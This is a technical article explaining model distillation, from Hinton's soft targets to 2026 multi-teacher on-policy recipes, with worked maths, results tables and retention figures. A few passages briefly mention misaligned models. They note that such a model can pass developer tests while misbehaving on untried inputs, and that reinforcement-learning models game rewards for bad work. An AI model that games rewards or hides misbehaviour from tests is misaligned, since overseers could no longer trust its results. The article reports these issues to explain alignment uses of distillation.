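# Model distillation: compressing a large model into a smaller one, and using the copy as an alignment step

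## What is model distillation?

Model distillation, or knowledge distillation, is a machine-learning method in which one model, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller. Developers run the teacher on a large set of inputs, record its outputs, and train the student to give similar outputs for the same inputs. A small model needs less memory and computing power, so a company can serve more people with it or run it on a phone. The student also often performs better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

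Researchers first developed the method for classifiers, which sort images or sounds into categories. Developers of language models now also use it to combine the skills of several models into one, or to give a model a desired behavior. Under some safety proposals, people would copy a model they do not trust into a new one, then check the copy. Whether the copy is trustworthy depends on what passes to it from the original.

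### Networks, logits and language models

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The weights and some other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes on examples (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A formula called the loss measures how bad the mistakes are. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the network changes, and training uses it to move the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

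A classifier ends by computing a raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are all positive and add up to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so an option whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always e² (about 7.4) times as probable.

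A language model works like a classifier with a very large number of options, called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each token a probability of coming next in the text. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Developers build such models in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm rewards the model's desirable outputs and penalises the rest, so that the model produces desirable ones more often.

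A model is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend or value. A misaligned model may still be very capable. It may also pass every test its developers thought of, because it can misbehave on inputs that nobody tried.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Distillation is one of several ways to produce a model that needs less memory or compute. Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that contribute little to the output. Quantization keeps the parameters but stores them less precisely, for instance in 8 or 4 bits each. Both methods modify the existing network, whereas distillation trains another one and leaves the original unchanged. Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*.

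The student therefore does not need to have the same internal structure as the teacher. It can have fewer layers, a different design, or be a different type of model. A quantized network contains rounded versions of the original's parameters, whereas a student that starts from random parameters learns from the teacher only through the teacher's outputs.

In practice, developers can combine distillation with other compression methods. Because training a new language model from scratch is expensive, they often prune the teacher into a smaller network and then train that network with the original model as its teacher, as von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) describe in *UniComp*. The student then inherits some of the teacher's parameters. Developers can also distil first and quantize afterwards. The order matters because each step changes the set of functions the model can compute, which also changes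 the best training settings, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

### Compressing an ensemble

The modern method goes back to *Model Compression*, a 2006 paper by Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil. Their teacher was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Different models tend to err on different inputs, so averaging cancels many of the errors, but every query has to go through every model.

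Buciluă and colleagues collected or generated many unlabelled inputs, ran the ensemble on them, and trained a single neural network on its answers. Lei Jimmy Ba and Caruana later wrote in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) that the networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

The inputs for this step make up the transfer set, and they need no human labels because the teacher supplies the answers. In *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) point out that this is much easier than training a model on a fixed stock of labelled examples, because someone training a student can create a new input and run the teacher on it to get the exact target value, as often as the budget allows.

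The inputs still have to look like the ones the student will meet later. Buciluă and colleagues had a procedure for this, MUNGE, which makes new data points by combining and perturbing existing ones. Liu and colleagues compared it with several alternatives when they squeezed a "forest" of 500 decision trees into a single tree that predicts whether a web page will stay of interest. Their score, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking:

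| Single tree's training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| True labels, no teacher | 0.731 |
| Teacher's answers on its own training data | 0.856 |
| Teacher's answers on MUNGE data | 0.878 |
| Teacher's answers on inputs from a generative network | 0.882 |
| (The 500-tree teacher itself) | 0.889 |

*Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis by Papamakarios (2015), shows how a bad transfer set hurts the student. Papamakarios distilled an ensemble of 30 networks that read handwritten digits into one network with a tenth as many hidden units (those between input and output) as each of the originals. The ensemble, which served as the teacher, was right on 98.67% of test images. A student trained on the teacher's answers to real digit images reached 97.46%, but a student trained on its answers to random noise reached only 91.98%. That is still surprisingly good for a network that had trained on no digits.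 But the teacher was the same in both cases, so the choice of inputs alone lowered accuracy by more than five points. Training makes the student agree with the teacher on the transfer set, but agreement on other inputs is not guaranteed and has to be measured.

A small network can become more accurate by learning from a teacher's outputs than from the original labels. Ba and Caruana argue that a small network can often represent a better function than current training algorithms find from the labels. In their speech experiments, a network with a single hidden layer of about 8,000 units misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds after training on the original labels. A similar network trained to mimic an ensemble of nine deep networks misidentified 21.6%. This was slightly better than a deeper network with about as many parameters (21.9%), but well short of the ensemble itself (18.5%). Ba and Caruana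 suggest that the teacher's outputs are easier to learn from because they remove some labeling errors and replace abrupt boundaries with graded scores.

### Soft targets and temperature

The name "distillation" and the best-known version of the method come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They observed that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities, called the soft target, includes this information, while the label "BMW" leaves it out.

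A good teacher model is usually very confident, so it gives wrong answers probabilities close to zero. In the digit example from "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", one handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the reverse might be true. The difference reflects the shapes of the two handwritten 2s, but probabilities this small have almost no effect on an ordinary loss.

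Hinton and colleagues' remedy is to divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. If the teacher's logits are v₁, v₂ and so on, its probability for option i becomes

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher T shrinks the gaps between logits, which flattens the probabilities. If the BMW picture gets logits of 5, 2 and 0, the exponentials at T = 1 are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 156.8. At T = 4 the logits become 1.25, 0.5 and 0.

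| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.947 | 0.57 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.047 | 0.27 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.006 | 0.16 |

From the T = 4 column, the student learns that this object is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot. The T = 1 column contains the same fact, and the ratio between the two probabilities is even larger there (7.4 versus 1.65), but both are so small that getting them wrong barely increases the student's loss. Raising the temperature makes the student's training depend more on this information without adding to it.

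The full recipe has two losses, both cross-entropies. The cross-entropy between target probabilities p and the student's probabilities q is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is lowest when q equals p. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on q.

1. Run the teacher on an input and compute its soft target at a high temperature T.
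2. Run the student on the same input, compute its probabilities at the same T, and take the cross-entropy with the soft target.
3. If the true label is known, also compute the student's probabilities at T = 1 and take the cross-entropy with that label.
4. Add the two with weights, and adjust the student's parameters to reduce the sum:

loss = a · T² · (soft-target loss at T) + (1 − a) · (true-label loss at T = 1)

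After training, the student runs at temperature T = 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the true label than on the soft targets. Including the true label helps because a small student cannot match the soft targets exactly, and it is better if its errors lean toward the right answer. In later image experiments, Liu and colleagues put 0.9 or 0.95 of the weight on the soft targets.

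The factor T² is there for balance. Write z for the student's logits and q for its probabilities at temperature T. The gradient of the soft-target loss with respect to one student logit is

(qᵢ − pᵢ) / T

One factor of 1/T comes from dividing the logits by T. A second one is hidden in the difference qᵢ − pᵢ, since a high temperature flattens both distributions and so brings them closer together. When T is large, exp(x/T) is approximately 1 + x/T. With N options, and with both sets of logits shifted so that they average zero, qᵢ is then about (1 + zᵢ/T)/N and pᵢ about (1 + vᵢ/T)/N. The gradient comes to roughly

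(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

Doubling a high temperature cuts the gradient from the soft targets to about a quarter. Without a correction, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the teacher and the true label. Multiplying the soft-target loss by T² keeps that balance roughly constant.

A student might swap the teacher's logits for the two wrong answers, giving 5 for BMW, 0 for garbage truck and 2 for carrot. Its true-label loss is the same as a perfect copy's, because that loss depends only on the probability of "BMW". At T = 1, its soft-target loss is 0.08 above the minimum. At T = 4, after scaling by T² = 16, the gap is 0.85, about ten times as large.

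In the same approximation, zᵢ − vᵢ is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², half the squared difference between the student's logit and the teacher's. When the temperature is high compared with the logits, distillation therefore amounts to matching logits directly, which Caruana and his collaborators were already doing before 2015. In the BMW example, the approximation is rough at T = 4 (it gives 0.56, 0.31 and 0.14) and accurate to within 0.002 at T = 20.

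The equivalence depends on shifting the logits to an average of zero. Ba and Caruana give the example of a teacher producing logits of 10, 20 and 30 on one input and −10, 0 and 10 on another. Softmax turns both into the same probabilities at any temperature. They argue that the teacher treats the two inputs very differently, and that a student can learn this difference from raw logits but not from probabilities. In their experiments, matching logits also worked better than minimising the KL divergence.

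Hinton and colleagues were less sure that more detail is always better. At lower temperatures, training puts little weight on matching the teacher's very negative logits. Those logits may be mostly noise, because the teacher's own training hardly constrained them, but they may also contain useful knowledge. Whether ignoring them helps has to be tested, and the answer seems to depend on the size of the student. When their digit-recognition student had 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best, presumably because so small a network can't capture all the detail in the teacher's outputs.

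### The 2015 experiments

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and was trained with strong regularization (measures that keep a network from memorising its examples) and with copies of the images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with two hidden layers of 800 units and no regularization, made 146 errors. When the same small network was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20, it made 74. The small network's training images were not shifted, so any benefit it got from shifted digits came through the soft targets.

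The student closed about nine tenths of the gap, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation because the small network that made 146 errors was trained without any regularization. Ordinary regularization might have closed part of the gap without a teacher. In Papamakarios's digit experiments, with a much smaller student and the full training set, the advantage over training on the labels was 0.32 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.33. The advantage rose to 2.2 points when only a tenth of the training images were available and a generative model supplied extra inputs.

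Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it recognised 87% of the threes despite having trained on none. Most of the errors occurred because the bias for "3", a constant that the network adds to that digit's logit, was far too low after training without any 3s. Raising this bias by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes, so the student got 98.6% of the threes right.

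The researchers chose the value 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so the 98.6% is slightly inflated. Still, a single constant can't describe what a 3 looks like. The student must have learned that from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, which could show that one 8 looked a bit like a 3 and that a certain 2 looked more like one. In a harsher version, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student then got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction to two biases. A teacher can evidently pass on a lot about a category that is absent from the student's training images, and a person looking through those images would find no sign of it.

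For the second test, Hinton and colleagues used a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android's voice search. It had about 85 million parameters and was trained on 2,000 hours of English speech. For each short slice of sound, or frame, the network picked one of 14,000 labels. The researchers trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points, averaged their predictions, and distilled the average into a single network of that design.

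| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ten networks averaged | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| One distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept about 86% of the ensemble's gain in frame accuracy with a tenth of the computation. But the ensemble's whole gain in word error rate, the measure users care about, was 0.2 points, or about 46 words on a test set of 23,000, which is weak evidence for any conclusion. An earlier speech project by another group had distilled a large network into a small one at T = 1, and Hinton and colleagues report that it closed only 28% of the gap between the large and small networks. The two set-ups differ too much to attribute the difference in results to temperature alone.

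The researchers also trained the network on only 3% of the speech data. With ordinary labels, it overfitted badly. Its test accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so they had to stop the training early. With soft targets, it settled at 57.0% without early stopping, less than two points below the network trained on all the data. The soft targets came from a teacher model trained on the full data set, so they passed on to the student some of what the teacher had learned from the other 97%.

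### Temperature in language models

High temperatures have not worked as well for language models. In the experiments of *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a temperature of 1 produced the best students at every model size. The paper's explanation is that an image usually has one true label, with the interesting structure hidden in the probabilities of the wrong labels, while a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations. The teacher's ordinary probabilities are already spread over these continuations, and the student should learn that spread. Most distillation methods for language models now leave the temperature at 1, according to *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), although how temperature interacts with the choice of loss remains poorly understood.

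Even for image classifiers, dividing the student's logits by T, as the 2015 recipe does, looks optional. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which students generalised better when only the teacher's logits were divided by T. All of these variants assume that the developer can read the teacher's probabilities. With language models the developer often can't, and many students train only on text that the teacher generated.

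## How are language models distilled today?

Methods for distilling language models differ mainly in where the training text comes from and how much of the teacher's output they require. A developer who runs the teacher on their own machines can read its probability for every possible next token, while a customer using it through a chat service usually gets only the finished text.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the developer needs from the teacher |
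|---|---|---|
| Matching next-token probabilities | People, the teacher or another model | Its probabilities at every position |
| Sequence-level distillation | The teacher | Only its text |
| On-policy distillation | The student | At least the probability of each token the student wrote |
| Self-distillation | Usually the student | The same, but teacher and student are versions of one model |

### Training on text from elsewhere

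The most direct method applies soft targets to text. The developer runs both models over a passage, and at each position training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. Storing the soft targets can take a lot of space. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so a 500-token passage would produce 500 soft targets with over 50 million numbers in total. Developers can save space by storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position. The method is simplest if both models split text into the same tokens, since otherwise the two lists of probabilities don't line up.

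Sequence-level distillation needs only text. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, usually discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest token by token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the method to a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush. DeepSeek used it to pass on the skills of R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, by fine-tuning much smaller models on that reasoning.

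Developers can filter a teacher model's outputs strictly before training on them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how an older model, QwQ-32B, solved problems with known answers to produce training data for the largest Qwen3 models. The developers then removed solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, and those that switched languages midway. So even a developer's flagship model may start post-training (everything after pretraining) on text from another model.

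Without filtering, training on the teacher's text gives the same loss on average as training on its probabilities. If the teacher gives token i a probability of pᵢ, it writes that token a fraction pᵢ of the time, and the student's loss is then −log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the student's probability for that token. Averaged over many samples, the loss is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is the cross-entropy with the soft target. But each sampled text contains only one token per position, so the student needs many more examples to learn the teacher's probabilities.

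### Why errors compound

Both of these methods are off-policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which for a language model is the next token. Off-policy training uses text that another policy produced. After training, the student has to continue its own text, and one odd token can create a context that no training example covered. The student's next token is then more likely to be wrong too.

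Song and Zheng cite a classic result from imitation learning. If a learner errs at a small rate ε in situations the expert visits, the extra error it accumulates over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² in the worst case. Suppose a student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the teacher's path at each token, and everything it writes after that is useless. It wastes half a token on average in a 100-token answer and about 48 in a 1,000-token answer, nearly a hundred times as many. A student that recovered after a single bad token would waste only 0.01 tokens in the shorter answer and 0.1 in the longer one.

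Real models often recover, so this is an upper limit. But models that reason at length can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, and at that length even a rare failure to recover is a serious problem.

### On-policy distillation

The remedy is to train the student on its own text, mistakes included. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an influential 2025 article from an American AI company, describes the procedure:

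1. Give the student a prompt and let it write an answer, or part of one.
2. Run the teacher over that answer to find the probability it gives each token at that point. The teacher doesn't write anything.
3. Score each token by the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Make tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, then repeat with new answers from the updated student.

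If the student assigned a 50% probability to a token it wrote and the teacher assigns it 5%, the score is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If the teacher assigns it 90%, the score is +0.59. Because the teacher scores the student's own text, the student gets feedback on what it actually writes, including what it writes after a mistake.

Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small student model treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

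Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given this attempt a single mark for being wrong, without showing where the mistake was. Sequence-level distillation would have shown the student a good solution, but not how to continue from a bad start. On-policy distillation gives the student feedback on every token of the text it writes itself. Two 2023 methods, MiniLLM and GKD, applied this idea to language models, and developers of large models have adopted it widely since 2025.

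The scores cover only tokens that the student wrote, so a bad score makes a token less likely without identifying a better one. If the student gives the right token a probability near zero, it will almost never write that token and so almost never receive a good score for it. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first, so that it has at least some chance of producing what the teacher typically writes, and then switch to on-policy training.

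Developers can also compare more tokens at each position. DeepSeek uses the whole vocabulary because scoring only the sampled token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. To avoid storing all those probabilities, its system saves the output of each teacher's last layer and recomputes the logits when it needs them. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small model for reading documents, reports better results from comparing several likely tokens than from scoring one. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on the sampled token alone, although its developers' software could handle full distributions. Scoring one token takes less computation and may be good enough when teacher and student are already similar.

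### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between teacher and student depends on the order in which one takes them. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's:

forward KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

reverse KL = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Forward KL is an average over the tokens the teacher would choose, and it is large when the student gives one of them too little probability. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices instead, so it is large when the student gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. Both are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, but they can rank imperfect students differently.

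Suppose the teacher assigns equally high probability to two tokens and low probability to a third. Student A spreads its probability evenly, while student B concentrates its probability on one of the two likely tokens. KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
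| Student A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for student A. Student B gives the second token too little probability, which adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02), or 1.57 nats, to its divergence, and the first token subtracts only 0.33. Reverse KL is lower for B, because A puts a third of its probability on the poor token, which adds 0.94 nats to A's divergence.

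A student too small to copy its teacher fully must either cover all the teacher's answers and produce some bad ones too, or settle on a few good answers and lose variety. Student A, which takes the first approach, would write the poor token a third of the time, enough to ruin a long chain of reasoning. Student B, which takes the second, would write it no more often than the teacher does, but would almost never give the second good answer. The second approach suits a mathematics problem, where one sound method is enough, better than a request for twenty different story ideas.

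Training on the teacher's text minimises forward KL, since the teacher picks the tokens. In the on-policy procedure above, the average score of the student's tokens is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising the scores lowers the reverse KL. But the direction of the KL can be chosen separately from the source of the text. For example, *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on its own text with forward KL at each position, computed over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and a single category for all the others.

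Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a student can get a low value only by writing text that the teacher also assigns high probability. This avoids a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where models learn to earn high rewards for bad work. It doesn't help if the teacher itself assigns high probability to bad text.

The teacher's preferences may also have little to do with reaching a correct answer. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* on two small students, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They had each student complete the same problems many times from many intermediate points to measure how often each choice of token led to a correct answer. From this they worked out the ideal update at each point and compared it with the update distillation would make, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

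With the smaller student on a set of exam questions, the weighted average was 0.118 for wrong attempts and 0.021 for correct ones. The guidance was more useful where the student was failing, but even there most of the update pointed in an unrelated direction. Some of the disagreement between teacher and student was only about style, such as "four" versus "4". (Armandpour and colleagues use the label "forward" for the direction that most researchers call reverse.)

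### When the teacher is the same model

In self-distillation, the teacher is another version of the student. One way to make the teacher better than the student is to give it extra information. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this with its Composer 2.5 model, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The developers insert a hint describing the desired behavior into the prompt and record the model's probabilities. They then train the same model to match those probabilities without the hint, until it behaves as if the hint were there.

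The extra information can also be a worked solution or feedback on a failed attempt, and its form affects how good the guidance is. When Armandpour and colleagues gave the larger of their students a summary of a correct solution instead of the full text, the guidance came almost twice as close to the ideal update. The same change made the guidance slightly worse for the smaller student, perhaps because that model needed to see every step.

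The teacher can also be an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved before some later training. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an assistant model on a mix of internal company documents and chat examples. The model learned much of the documents' content, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. The researchers then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original model as the teacher. The score recovered to 83%, and the model kept its knowledge of the documents.

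Distilling from an old checkpoint can also erase new abilities. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning and distilled its earlier checkpoint into it. The model lost almost all of its improvement. Thinking Machines' model kept its new knowledge probably because the chat prompts were unrelated to the documents. A developer who wants to restore one ability this way therefore has to choose prompts that don't affect the new ones.

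Fine-tuning a model on its own text doesn't preserve its behavior. When Thinking Machines tried this, their 32-billion-parameter model became worse at following instructions. This is probably because any finite batch of text differs slightly from the model's real probabilities, so each update shifts the model a little. The text then comes from an earlier version of the model rather than the current one. On-policy distillation avoids this drift because the teacher stays fixed and training keeps moving the student back toward it.

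### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Developers still commonly compress large models into smaller ones. The Qwen3 developers put only their largest models through all four stages of post-training, then used them to teach six smaller models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The smaller models first trained on text that the teachers had written. They then generated their own answers and learned to match the probabilities of a teacher with either 32 or 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-phase recipe for models that also process images. Google trained Gemma 3 with a large teacher as well, and Hugging Face infers the same of Gemma 4 because Google describes a similar recipe for it.

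The newer use of distillation is to combine skills. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model at mathematics, programming or office work. But training a model in all these areas at once causes interference between them, and training it in one area after another makes it lose some of what it learned earlier. Many developers now train a separate specialist model for each area and distil all the specialists into one student, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

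This method became prominent through the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which covers a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and a specialist model for that subject scores every token. One specialist covers safety. In areas without a better specialist, such as general knowledge, the teacher is the student's starting version, presumably to preserve those abilities while others change. Xiaomi's developers also add an ordinary reward for correct final answers.

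DeepSeek went further and replaced a whole stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialists. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL from the student to each one:

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialistᵢ)

Some of these specialists reason longer than others before answering, so the final model can work in a quick or a thorough mode. NVIDIA added a similar stage to its post-training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which also used more than ten teachers, according to Hugging Face.

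For NVIDIA's next generation, the specialists and the student all started from the same checkpoint (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). A token's score goes to minus infinity as the teacher's probability for that token approaches zero, so in the second round of distillation the developers used a blend of 20% teacher and 80% frozen student as the target. The blend gives every token at least 80% of the frozen student's probability, so the score starts out no lower than ln(0.8), about −0.22.

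*GLM-5* (2026), which describes another large Chinese model, uses distillation to recover skills that weakened during training. The model is trained for several goals in turn, and in a final stage the checkpoints from the end of earlier stages serve as its teachers.

In most of these cases the student is no smaller than its teachers. Hugging Face points out that the specialists are usually copies of the same base model, each with extra training in one area. Distillation then combines their skills without compressing the model. It can also do both, as with OvisOCR3, where five specialists with 4 billion parameters each were distilled into one student with 0.8 billion.

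Using closely related models as teachers also keeps training stable. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) merged three specialists into a 30-billion-parameter student, then repeated the experiment with a much larger and stronger outside model as the mathematics teacher. The outside model initially diverged from the student about five times as much as the original specialist had (0.19 versus 0.04 nats per token). The student got worse at mathematics, and in one version of the experiment training collapsed after about 18 steps.

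Li and colleagues found something similar with much smaller models. When two teachers had roughly equal test scores, the better student came from the one whose likely next tokens initially overlapped more with the student's. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text beforehand increased the overlap and made runs succeed that would otherwise have failed. So a large outside teacher can work, but its student needs more preparation than a copy of the same model does.

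### What it costs

The best-known compute figures come from the Qwen3 developers, who further trained the same off-policy distilled model in two ways. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and produced better test results than reinforcement learning, which took 17,920.

Researchers at Thinking Machines set out to reproduce this. They fine-tuned a base model with 8 billion parameters on solutions to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on a mathematics competition, and then compared ways to reach 70%. On-policy distillation took about 77,000 prompts and 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, counting both the teacher and the student. They estimated that more fine-tuning on existing solutions would have taken 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, nine times as many, or about 30 times as many if a teacher first had to write those solutions.

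These ratios are less reliable than they look, because nobody ran the longer fine-tuning. The researchers extrapolated a trend line to two million prompts. They also calculated the compute for a teacher with 32 billion parameters, but used one with 8 billion because it worked slightly better.

In another test, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student caught up in fewer than 10 steps. It also needed only shorter texts and smaller batches, so the total saving in compute was 50- to 100-fold, excluding the compute used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for strategies that work, whereas a student only has to learn the final strategy. The teacher still has to be trained, so the saving is largest when a good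 teacher already exists or can teach many students.

Small teams can copy a behavior that a model can already produce. *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), by the open-source AI software group LMSYS, describes using a single machine with eight GPUs to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly.

When a student learns from several specialists, most of the search happens earlier, while the specialists are being trained. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the student needed only 25,000 to 30,000 samples each for instruction following and software engineering to reach its teachers' level, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 per subject. But training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000, so the multi-teacher route used about as many samples in total as the mixed one, or slightly more. It produces a somewhat better model and makes development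 easier, because separate teams can train the specialists in parallel, and if one run fails, the others don't have to start again.

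## How much of the teacher's ability does the student keep?

Developers often report what share of the teacher's score a student reaches. This share can look excellent even when distillation has added nothing. In the digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the distilled student classified 99.26% of test images correctly and the teacher 99.33%, so the student reached 99.9% of the teacher's score. But the same small network reached 99.2% of the teacher's score after ordinary training without a teacher.

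A more informative measure is capability retention, the share of the teacher's advantage over an ordinarily trained small model that the student recovers. If T is the teacher's score, S the student's, and B the score of the baseline (a model of the student's size trained without the teacher), then

retention = (S − B) / (T − B)

Retention is 0 if distillation added nothing, 1 if the student matched its teacher, and negative if distillation made the student worse. On the digits, the baseline made 79 more errors than the teacher, and distillation removed 72 of them, so retention was 0.91.

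| Experiment (accuracy, %) | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Score ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2015 | 98.54 | 99.26 | 99.33 | 99.9% | 91% |
| Speech frames, 2015 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 61.1 | 99.5% | 86% |
| Speech sounds, Ba and Caruana, 2014 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 96% | 33% |

Ba and Caruana's student reached 96% of its teacher's score but closed only a third of the gap.

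The usefulness of retention as a measure depends on the baseline, and the 2015 digit baseline was weak. Retention also becomes unreliable when the teacher is barely better than the baseline, because the formula then divides by almost zero.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known distilled reasoning models date from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on these students. For comparison with the 32-billion-parameter student, it trained a base model of the same size with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

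| Test | Baseline (32B) | Student (32B) | R1 | Score ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 91% | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 87% | 66% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 97% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 87% | 43% |

The student's score is the same fraction of the teacher's in programming and science, but the student recovered two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the teacher in one and less than half in the other. The baseline is strong because it had its own long course of reinforcement learning. Retention would be higher if measured against the untrained base model.

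These percentages are less precise than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of the distilled 32B model with scores from 60 to 80. With the baseline's and teacher's scores held fixed, a single run could have given a retention anywhere from 40% to 101%. The same runs averaged about 67.5 on GPQA Diamond, five points above DeepSeek's own figure. That would raise retention on science from 43% to 76%, although a different test set-up would probably have changed the baseline's and teacher's scores too. Retention figures are only comparable if one group measured all three models repeatedly and in the same way.

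The smaller students lost more of the teacher's ability, and the loss varied by subject. The 1.5B student solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model of the time. But it scored only 33.8% on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing would give 25%.

Part of what small students lose is reliability. When DeepSeek's developers took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the 7B student solved 83.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 55.5% in a single attempt. With the same method, the 32B student also scored 83.3% and R1 scored 86.7%. On this test, the 7B student could usually find the right answer, but often not on the first try.

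### Skills and facts

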